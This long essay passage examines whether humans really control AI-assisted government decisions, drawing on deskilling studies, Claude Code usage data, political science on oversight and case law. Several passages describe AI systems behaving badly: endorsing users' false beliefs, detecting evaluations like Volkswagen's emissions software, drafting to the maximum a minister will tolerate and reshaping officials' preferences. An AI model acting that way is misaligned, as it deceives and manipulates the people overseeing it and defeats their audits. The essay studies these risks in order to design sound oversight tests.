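An official can add something to a machine's recommendation only while she can still do the work herself. The best-known evidence that this ability can decline comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors then used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done in the three months after.

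Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have lost the habit of searching the whole image because the AI usually marked the important areas.

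The comparison was not randomised, and other things could have changed over the six months, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for a skill built over 2,000 examinations to fade. The doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability, in which case a few weeks of unaided work might restore their concentration. Researchers would have to follow the same doctors for longer to find out.

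People who start with AI may never learn to do the work themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster on average. Participants who asked it to explain things learned more than those who only asked it for code.

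If planners or caseworkers lose skill in the same way, a department is less able to manage without AI than one would expect from the size of its staff. Eight planners who have spent five years approving drafts may be unable to decide forty appeals a week from the original papers.

### How people supervise AI in ordinary use

Most of the experiments last an hour or less. Records from AI companies cover far more use over longer periods, though the companies choose what to publish. Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn these requests off. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% after about 750 sessions. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that trust built up steadily,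 but notes that experienced users may also just have adjusted the settings to suit their preferences.

The same users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. That might be better supervision, because an interruption is stronger evidence than an approval that the person noticed something. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

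How often people accept a machine's recommendation depends heavily on what it is about. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's account of auto mode, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A user has less reason to hold an opinion about a command, such as deleting a temporary folder, than about a plan for something she wants to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it.

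These users keep control at the higher level, like the minister in the earlier planning example who could control policy without controlling each appeal. How well they use that control seems to depend on what they know. When a session ran into trouble, users rated as novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The study rated expertise in the subject rather than in programming, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert. But an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so it may have rated users as more expert because their sessions went well.

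People sometimes hand over important personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The paper describes users who adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed and then filed documents, ended relationships or moved house. Others regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred in their conversations.

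The people who regretted a message had noticed that the words were not theirs. Most of those who acted on a false belief expressed no regret and went on believing it. The researchers could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the conversation, so they may have missed many cases. This lack of regret is a reason not to rely on asking officials whether they feel in control, since a caseworker who has absorbed the system's view of back pain would say yes.

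### Changes to the procedure that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice, a form of cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced it more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. A department that introduced such a rule could therefore expect complaints, and the staff most inclined to accept advice without question might improve least.

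The order may matter less when the advice is very good. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which 70 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first were right about 85% of the time, and those who gave their own opinion first about 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the AI alone (about 90%). Deciding first protected the doctors' independence with little or no loss of accuracy. In Douglas County, deciding first reduced accuracy more, if the scores were any good, because teams that had already decided almost never changed their minds.

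It also takes time, so the minister could do it for only a few of her forty appeals. If she spent 20 minutes reading the original papers for each of five appeals chosen at random, she would have four minutes left for each of the other 35, which is less than before.

Explanations are easier to provide but have a poor record of reducing over-reliance. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased AI model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When it also showed which parts of the image had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two was too small to rule out chance. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can even increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much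 easier than working it out. Linking each sentence of the minister's summary to the page it came from would probably make checking that easy, unlike adding a paragraph on why the houses are a good idea.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave found that paying people for accuracy and immediately telling them whether they were right also improved performance, but wrong advice still made people less accurate than they were without the chatbot. Most officials could not get feedback that quickly. It may take years, for example, to learn whether a house floods.

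The easiest change is to remove the extra work that an override requires. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that people would then correct more wrong recommendations. They might also make more mistaken overrides, like those of the bail judges. An agency could ask a caseworker for one sentence of reasons whether she approves or overrides a recommendation, and later compare the results of her overrides with those of her approvals.

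Some organisations will conclude that people check so badly that it is better not to ask them. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an automated check would replace most approval requests in Claude Code by default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Green (2022) draws a different lesson from similar evidence in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight such policies expect, and that the promise of a human check makes governments more willing to adopt flawed systems. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its particular form of human oversight works. The benefits agency would have to test its oversight before installing the system, while it still had caseworkers who had never used one.

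## How to tell agreement from submission

An agency that tests its human oversight, as Green proposes, must first decide what counts as passing. The number of refusals is a poor guide, because a minister who never rejects a draft may be powerless, or may be so powerful that her advisers send her only drafts she will accept. Niu calls this kind of problem observational equivalence, meaning that two very different arrangements leave the same record.

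### Influence without refusals

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described how a person can have power without any refusals on record, which he called the rule of anticipated reactions. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, had said that public opinion forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that officials there considered almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to their plans, so they avoided policies that would cause trouble and rarely had to reverse one.

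Under Friedrich's rule, an occasional reversal is a sign of much wider influence. If Parliament has once made the Foreign Office back down, it probably also affects many decisions that never lead to open conflict. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the advisers learning from the reversal. When the planning minister rejects a draft, her refusal may improve hundreds of later drafts if the contractor changes the standard query in response. If nobody passes the rejection on, the system will make the same recommendation next week.

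### The dispute over Congress and its agencies

American political scientists argued about the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Congress rarely held hearings on the regulatory agencies it had created and usually gave their budgets and appointments only brief attention. Many observers concluded that the agencies did as they liked.

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested that conclusion on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In a shorter account, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, they pointed out that rare hearings would also fit a theory of strong control. Congressional committees can reward obedient agencies with money, influence the choice of their leaders before any public hearing, and have staff monitor them informally, saving investigations for agencies that get out of hand.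 The more effective this "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress has to use it.

Because both theories predicted few hearings, Weingast and Moran looked instead at whether the FTC's work changed when the views of the senators who supervised it did. They measured those views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, when members of the Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs had higher ratings. At those times, it brought a smaller share under older laws on fur and wool labels and on protecting small businesses.

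After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it the year before. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. Congress then attacked the FTC in public hearings and stopped several of its projects, including a proposed rule on advertising to children. The press described the FTC as a runaway agency that Congress had finally brought under control. Weingast and Moran thought the FTC had been doing what the previous subcommittee wanted and could not drop its unfinished cases quickly enough to keep up with the new one. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee.

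Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The statistical estimates stop in 1976, just before the turnover that would have tested them best. The theory also fits both outcomes too easily, since a quiet period counts as successful control and an open fight counts as control in action. Other influences on the FTC also changed. In 1969 Ralph Nader's researchers and an American Bar Association commission both criticised it as ineffective, and President Nixon appointed new leaders who reorganised it. Congress had passed the Truth in Lending Act only in 1968, so cases under it would probably have increased for a while whatever the senators thought. In *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission*, Muris (1986) examined how far congressional control extended, and Weingast and Moran published a reply.

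Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, raise two further objections to studies of this kind. First, the studies concentrate on public controversies and can miss pressure behind the scenes. Second, an agency may have shaped the politicians' views. If the FTC has taught senators what to want, its cases will match the senators' ratings even though the agency influenced the senators, not the reverse. They cite the historian of bureaucracy Daniel Carpenter, who found that some American agencies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries built enough public support to change what elected politicians wanted.

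Even a convincing result would have shown control only by a subcommittee, and Weingast and Moran themselves warned that committees may be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole. A test of control therefore has to specify whose control it measures. An AI system might respond promptly to the head of government's staff and hardly at all to the minister who signs its letters.

### Two offices with the same override rate

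Suppose a northern and a southern benefits office each receive 10,000 AI recommendations a year and override 1% of them. An auditor then adds to each office's workload 200 files whose recommendations contradict the medical evidence. Staff in the northern office catch 180 of these files, and staff in the southern office catch 2.

The southern office overrides 1% of ordinary recommendations and 1% of defective ones, so its staff catch no more defects than they would by overriding 1% of recommendations at random. The northern office overrides 90% of defective recommendations but only 1% of ordinary ones, so it can't be catching defects by rejecting everything.

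The gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of defects caught is about 85% to 94% in the north and 0% to 4% in the south. If the auditor had planted only 20 files in the north and staff had caught 18, the interval there would be wider, from about 68% to 99%.

If real defects are as easy to spot as the planted ones, and all the northern office's overrides are correct, its 100 overrides imply about 111 defective recommendations in the year, of which its staff missed about 11. The same calculation for the southern office would imply that all 10,000 of its recommendations were defective. That is absurd, so most of its overrides must have had other causes.

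The northern staff can evidently form their own judgement, but the test does not show that their judgement decides the claim. A manager might quietly reinstate the recommendations the staff reject, so each condition of effective control needs its own tests.

### Whether outcomes follow the decision-maker

One way to test dependence is to change what the decision-maker wants and see whether the results change. The planning department could rerun last month's forty appeals after replacing the minister's instruction to favour new housing with one to avoid building on flood plains. It should use appeals in which the law allows either result. If nine recommendations change and all nine concern flood plains, her priorities affect the advice. If none change, somebody else's priorities may be built into the system. The department should then repeat the test with her final decisions, because she might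 correct advice that did not reflect her priorities.

This test is compatible with the test for flattery, in which a recommendation should not change just because the minister favours approval, as long as the department separates facts from priorities. If a minister cares more about flooding, the system should recommend building on flood plains less often, but its estimate of the flood risk at each site should stay the same. If the estimate rises from 10% to 30% when her priorities change, the system is adjusting the evidence to suit her.

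A supplier could game the test by changing the language but not the results. The new draft might contain the phrase "the most careful regard to flood risk" and still approve the houses, so the department should count changed decisions. A new minister's arrival is a more natural test, but it has the same weakness as the FTC study, because an election that brings in a new minister may also change the budget, the law and public opinion.

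The department can also trace where changes to its decisions began, as researchers have done for the British Parliament, which often looks as if it approves whatever the government proposes. Russell, Gover and colleagues, in *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, followed 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012. Ministers proposed 886 of them, and Parliament agreed to 95% of those. Everyone else proposed 3,475. Parliament agreed to 125 of these but later overturned 99, so 26 of the 3,475 survived, or 0.7%.

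The researchers then linked amendments that would have had a similar effect at different stages of a bill. Typically, a member proposed a change and withdrew it after a minister promised to consider it, and the minister later introduced a version of it. This left 2,050 separate proposals, of which 476 contributed to a change in policy. People outside the government had started 294 of these. One unusual bill raised the outside share for the later years, but even between 2005 and 2010 slightly more than half of the successful proposals began outside the government.

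Failed amendments were also a poor measure of weakness. Opposition politicians told the researchers that they often proposed amendments to get information, advertise their own policies or embarrass ministers, without expecting to change the bill. An official who sends a draft back with a question may likewise only want an answer. If she later signs, her department should not count the return as a failed override.

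The planning department could save every version of a decision and record who first suggested each substantive change. If the minister asks about drainage and the system then adds a drainage requirement, the change began with her even though the system wrote it. A count of overrides would not reflect her influence because she accepted the final recommendation.

This record can also be manipulated. *Legislation at Westminster* (Russell and Gover, 2017) reports that the British government's own guide tells officials to prepare "possible concessions and fallback positions" before a bill reaches Parliament. A system could similarly include a condition it expects the minister to strike out, so that she appears to have improved the draft. An auditor could test for this by checking whether her changes affect who gets permission and for how many houses.

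Tracing also misses the influence that Friedrich described, because when officials have already abandoned a proposal, there is nothing to amend. Russell and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist Jean Blondel between reactive influence, which changes a proposal after it appears, and preventive influence, which affects what the government proposes. Their interviews provided some evidence of preventive influence. Russell and Gover report that ministers often absorb their backbenchers' concerns so thoroughly that they hardly notice doing it. Someone close to Tony Blair said that Blair had not wanted a law on corporate manslaughter, but his government passed one, partly to satisfy its own members of Parliament. Interviews with whoever configures an AI system could similarly ask which recommendations they changed because they expected the minister to object.

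Blondel and his colleagues also proposed measuring a legislature's "viscosity", or how much it slows and resists the government's bills. Their measures included how long members debated a bill, how many of them spoke and how many amendments they moved. An office could similarly record how long officials keep drafts open and how many questions they ask. This would reveal a minister who signs each letter after nine seconds. But officials can leave a draft open without reading it, and a good draft may pass quickly because the minister settled the difficult questions beforehand.

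### Judging without the adviser

Airport security software tests screeners by inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software displays a message that it was a test. An office can plant false recommendations in the same way, as long as it removes the planted files before any letter goes out.

Planted errors can make people more careful than usual. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the northern benefits office, 200 planted files would raise the share of defective files from about 1% to 3%, so its staff might catch fewer than 90% of defective files in an ordinary year. However, an office could plant errors permanently to keep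 its staff alert.

The airport tests also cover only part of the work. The test images check whether a screener recognises a weapon on a screen, but not the metal detectors, the searches or the attention of everyone else at the checkpoint. Results leaked in 2015 from undercover tests, which covered all of these, showed that testers had got banned items through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been seeing test images for years.

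The auditor should test the planning minister separately on false sentences in a summary and on missing documents, because an omission is much harder to notice. The auditor should leave some important documents in the file but out of the summary, to see whether she checks the file, and remove others from the file before the system writes its summary, to see whether she ever looks beyond it.

Staff can game the test by learning what planted files look like or telling each other which ones they have found, and managers can warn them before an audit. Even if nobody games it, the test includes only mistakes that the auditor has thought of, so it may miss a blind spot that the auditor shares with the staff and the system.

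A second test is to have the minister decide some cases without the system. She could take 30 old appeals chosen at random, read the original papers and write down a decision before seeing any recommendation. If she cannot reach a view in the time available, she is depending on the system for more than convenience. If she can, the department can compare her decisions with the system's recommendations.

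The auditor can then show the official the system's recommendations, some sound and others altered to defend a result that the evidence does not support, and record when she changes her mind. If she switches mainly for the sound recommendations, she is weighing the reasons. If she switches just as often for the altered ones, she is deferring to the system. She should not be able to consult an official who has already read the system's summary, and she should have roughly her usual amount of time, since a test with more time would not measure how she normally decides.

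Agreement in this test does not prove that she reached her view independently. If she learned planning policy from the system's briefings, she may reproduce its conclusions without consulting it.

### Rehearsing a refusal

The minister can test whether a refusal takes effect by rejecting some drafts without warning. Using dummy appeals, with letters addressed to the department itself, would keep the test from affecting real applicants. The department should record whether officials stop the letter, how long a replacement takes, how much work it requires and whether anybody penalises the person who refused.

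Suppose she rejects ten drafts. Officials stop eight of the letters, but the software sends the other two at midnight because nobody has told the technicians to hold them. The eight replacements take four days on average, and each requires six hours of a planner's time. Three of them repeat the old result with better arguments, although she had asked for a fresh assessment. The rehearsal would show that her refusals usually stop a letter but lead to a real reconsideration only half the time.

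A department that knows about the rehearsal can assign its best planners to it. A supplier may cooperate readily when a rehearsal costs it nothing, but argue about the contract when a refusal threatens its income. Ten rejections are also no substitute for a full week of working without the system. A rehearsal that covers only routine appeals will not show how the head of government would react to her blocking a favourite project.

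A successful rehearsal of a refusal makes a record with few or no refusals more reassuring, because it shows that the minister can use the power to refuse, Weingast and Moran's "club behind the door". The rehearsal may also change the drafts, because officials and suppliers who have seen a refusal work have more reason to consider what the minister will accept.

### Advisers that can pass the tests

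The minister may approve every draft because the system has learned to predict what she would decide herself. If she would write a permission for 50 houses and the system drafts one for 50, the outcome follows her judgement. But she would also approve every draft if the system had learned the most she will tolerate, which in the earlier example was 80 houses.

An official's unaided decisions can help distinguish agreement from submission. If she writes 50 when she works alone but signs 80 when the system drafts, the system has learned the limit of what she will accept. The department should also check what happens when she changes her mind, because a system that relies on her past decisions may keep drafting what she wanted last year. She could privately record her new view before the next drafts arrive. Even a good predictor may be wrong at first, but she should notice the mismatch and correct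 it.

Agreement is harder to tell from submission when the system has changed what she wants. The changed-priority test will show the system following her priorities, and she may defend them sincerely, as Carpenter's politicians might have defended their agencies' policies. On her first day in office, before using the system, she could decide 20 sample appeals and seal the answers. A year later, she could decide similar appeals without its advice. If she allows many more houses the second time, the system may have influenced her, but she may also have learned something about the housing shortage.

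An experiment could help distinguish agreement from submission. During training, the department could give one group of new officials drafts that usually propose 50 houses and another group drafts that usually propose 80, with the same evidence in both. If the groups later reach different results without drafts, the drafts have shifted their idea of what is normal. A department could not ethically do this with real appeals, and a few weeks of training might not reproduce the effect of several years in office. The experiment would also not detect an influence that both sets of drafts share, such as treating every appeal as a question about housing numbers.

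Some advisers may recognise that they are being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. AI systems may also detect tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could often distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use, though less well than people could. This can distort the results even if a system has no plan to deceive anyone, because it may treat an unusually tidy file with more care.

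The department can make test files harder to recognize by making small changes to real past appeals and mixing them into the normal workload. It can also compare results on test files with results on ordinary ones. Suppose the summaries include an important warning in 95% of test files, but a planner rereads a random sample of ordinary files and finds it in only 60% of the summaries. The department should then rely on the sample. The same comparison works for staff who have learned to spot planted files.

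### A cabinet with a mixed result

In a hypothetical cabinet, the ministers for health, transport and energy each receive 200 AI recommendations a year. Together they override 6 of the 600, or 1%. An auditor spends several months testing the three ministries. Since a minister might notice an error and sign anyway, the auditor asks the ministers to report any doubts privately before they decide.

| Test | Health | Transport | Energy |
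|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 200 decisions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Final decisions that changed with the minister's stated priorities, out of 20 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Changes of substance that began with the minister, out of 30 | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| False statements noticed, out of 20 | 17 | 16 | 3 |
| Missing documents noticed, out of 20 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Average time to replace a rejected draft | 3 days | 4 days | 7 weeks |

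The health minister has effective control of most of her decisions. They follow her priorities, she usually notices when something is wrong, and her officials can produce an alternative within days. She rarely needs to override the final drafts because many changes begin with her questions. She still fails to notice about a third of missing documents, so her control is weakest where the system has left something out.

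The transport minister understands his files nearly as well, and his officials would carry out a refusal. But he signed 13 of the 16 papers that he had privately said contained a false statement. The prime minister's office counts how often each minister departs from a recommendation, and he doesn't want to come last. The same office started 24 of the 30 changes to his drafts. He can judge and refuse, but the outcomes do not depend on him. The prime minister's office could correct this quickly by abolishing the count, although it might prefer to keep the influence the count gives it.

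The energy minister has some control over the general direction of policy because the supplier enters the cabinet's targets into the system. When she puts reliable supply ahead of low prices, the system recommends more reserve power stations. She can do little except approve individual decisions, since she rarely notices errors and only the supplier's staff can model the electricity grid. Her four overrides, the most of any minister, only changed the starting dates of projects. To regain control, she would have to hire people who can run a grid model and get the supplier to share its data, which could take years.

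The auditor therefore cannot give the cabinet a single answer about whether it still governs. An average would hide the differences between the ministries, and the ministry with the most overrides has the weakest control over its individual decisions.

The auditor could not tell from the planted errors whether the health minister's priorities came from the system, which she has used for six years. Nobody asked her to decide any sample cases before she started using it, so the auditor has no earlier judgements to compare with her present ones. The ministry could still ask her successor to decide 20 cases from the original papers before reading any AI summaries.

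## How the law separates a decision from a rubber stamp

Courts have to decide whether an official who signed somebody else's work made a decision of her own. A judge usually has only a signature, a file and some written statements as evidence, whereas the auditor who tested the three ministries had several months and could use planted errors and the ministers' private doubts. The rules courts apply are enforceable, unlike constitutional conventions, so a court can cancel a decision that an official merely signed.

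### The Kansas City stockyards

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture cut the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for selling livestock in Kansas City. An examiner had taken the testimony and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order. The agencies sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or their briefs, and knew only what his staff had told him in private.

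In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), market agencies alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without hearing or reading the evidence or the arguments. The US Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agencies had not had the "full hearing" that the statute required, because "the one who decides must hear." Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, and argument could be in writing, but the official who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence for them. The Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but took no responsibility for the order. If he had made the order himself, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the job to him.

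This rule protects independent judgement by requiring access to the evidence. A planning minister who knows a site only from the system's four paragraphs is close to the position the Secretary was alleged to be in. But the Court did not say how far the evidence may be sifted, so a summary that left out the engineers' warning might still be allowed. The rule also applies only where the law requires findings based on a hearing, and the Court expressly distinguished such cases from "ordinary administration".

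When the case returned, it emerged that the Secretary had read parts of the record, read the agencies' brief and discussed the case with officials. The Court thought this was enough, but in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) it cancelled the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case. Officials from the bureau that had argued the government's case had also drafted the Secretary's findings.

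The dispute reached the Supreme Court for a fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). A lower court had let the agencies question the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way, since a judge could not be either. In later cases it allowed such questioning if there was strong evidence of bad faith, or if the official had left no formal findings.

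An American official may therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but a challenger can seldom prove that she failed to do so. Approval software could make such failures easier to prove. Its log might show that she had a letter open for nine seconds and never opened the file, and a court could read the log without questioning her, though judges might decide to protect the log as well.

### Dictation and closed minds

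An English case from 1970 concerned a planning appeal much like the forty on the minister's desk. A company called Lavender wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The Minister of Housing had a policy of refusing such appeals if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The Minister of Agriculture objected, and Lavender lost its appeal.

The court cancelled the decision. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, explains that the minister was entitled to have a policy and ask for a colleague's opinion. But he had "in effect inhibited himself from exercising a proper discretion", because the policy let one objection outweigh everything else.

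The case illustrates two overlapping rules. An official acts under dictation if she lets somebody else make a decision that the law gave to her. She fetters her discretion if she applies a policy so rigidly that she will not listen to reasons for an exception. Both rules are meant to ensure that the outcome depends on her judgement. Courts look for evidence in written policies, in the reasons given and in how the official treated unusual cases. A claimant who could prove that caseworkers at the benefits agency felt obliged to "go with the recommendation" would have a good case.

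The agency could reply that it was treating claimants equally. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, observes in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that English courts increasingly value consistent policies, provided that officials allow exceptions where necessary. He suggests that using an automated system could be lawful if a human decision-maker can show that her oversight was more than a token gesture, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she considered all the relevant data. The last requirement would bring English law closer to the first *Morgan* ruling.

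An official's reasons have traditionally been useful evidence of whether she thought about a case. Sales cites a ruling that a Home Secretary fixing a prisoner's minimum term had to show "how his mind is working", and notes that courts distrust reasons written after a challenge begins. An AI system weakens this evidence because it can write careful reasons before the official has read anything. Those reasons will be on file before any challenge, but they may be no evidence of what she thought.

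The dictation rule is also easy to satisfy. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, thinks it is unlikely to apply if the official had some say in the process, for example by helping to choose the training data for an algorithm whose reasoning the official cannot follow. Butler argues that English courts concentrate too much on who makes the final decision. In one case, the Home Office relied on colleges to confirm that foreign students had a genuine place on a course. The Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation, because immigration officers made the final decision and had refused a "significant number" of students who had confirmations.

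An AI recommendation could pass in the same way, but a count of refusals proves little, as the two benefits offices with the same override rate showed.

### Deciding in a minister's name

The law does not require ministers to make most of their decisions personally. During the Second World War, a civil servant in the British government requisitioned a factory belonging to a food company called Carltona, and the company objected. In 1943 the Court of Appeal upheld the requisition because ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Under this rule, now called the Carltona principle, civil servants can decide in a minister's name while the minister answers to Parliament.

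Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that this is not strictly delegation. The official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the official's decision is legally the minister's own. The principle therefore does not protect the minister's effective control. It lets the minister leave all forty appeals to an official, and whether anyone has effective control then depends on that official.

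Parliament can require a minister to decide personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams was convicted of trying to escape. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed his convictions because the statute required the Secretary of State to consider the order himself. The wording of the statute was decisive, but Butler notes that the Court also considered the workload. A later Secretary of State had considered every such order personally, so the task was possible.

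Courts have extended Carltona from departments to government agencies such as the Highways Agency because a minister still answered for them. A minister could also answer for software, and the argument from workload is stronger now than in 1943. But the original ruling concerned responsible officials, whom a department can question, discipline or move to other work. Courts have refused to let prison governors use a minister's power to prolong a prisoner's segregation, partly because the minister's separate decision was meant to protect the prisoner.

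Sales says that we cannot assume the Carltona principle covers automated systems. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, points out that public law normally attributes a statutory power to a human being with political and social responsibility. Casale wants courts to ask how serious the decision is, what the algorithm can do and how much accountability the human decision-maker keeps. These are sensible questions, though Butler finds that judges have been reluctant to give much weight to how serious a decision is.

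A court seems unlikely to treat software as a minister's alter ego unless Parliament has authorised it. Parliament has done so in some areas. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Without such a statute, a court might find that there was no decision. In 2018 an Australian court held by a majority that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The ruling hurt the taxpayer, who had relied on the letter's favourable terms.

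A department can avoid this question by having an official approve each recommendation. Butler would prefer senior officials to make the important design choices themselves, such as how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to prevent one wrongful approval. He finds some support in a case about illegal punt operators on the River Cam, where the court held that the river's governing body had to set the policy on prosecutions but could let its river manager decide whom to prosecute. By the same reasoning, the planning minister could keep control of policy without reading every appeal. Butler doubts that courts will adopt this approach widely, because they usually treat a power as either fully delegable or not delegable at all.

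### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

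The obvious way around Article 22 is to put a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores to predict whether people would repay their debts. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general answer and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, the borrower would have no effective protection, because the rules would not apply to the credit agency, SCHUFA, and the lender would not know how the score worked.

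The ruling protects the requirement that the outcome depend on a person's judgement, and does so better than the English focus on who makes the final decision. But a high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to show whether the bank's staff used their own judgement, so a court would also need to know what they read and what happened when they disagreed with the score.

Dutch judges asked for that kind of evidence in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was hardly more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had.

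### Meaningful involvement in British law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The new rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, have applied since February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

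In 2021 Casale thought the British statute then in force probably did not cover decisions made only partly by an algorithm. The new wording makes it harder to avoid the rules with a token signature. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR about solely automated decisions, because it allows most of them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as medical records, so they would matter a great deal to the benefits agency.

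The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). The Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising these decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

### The EU's postponed oversight rules

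Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the design of a system rather than to individual decisions. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

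These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

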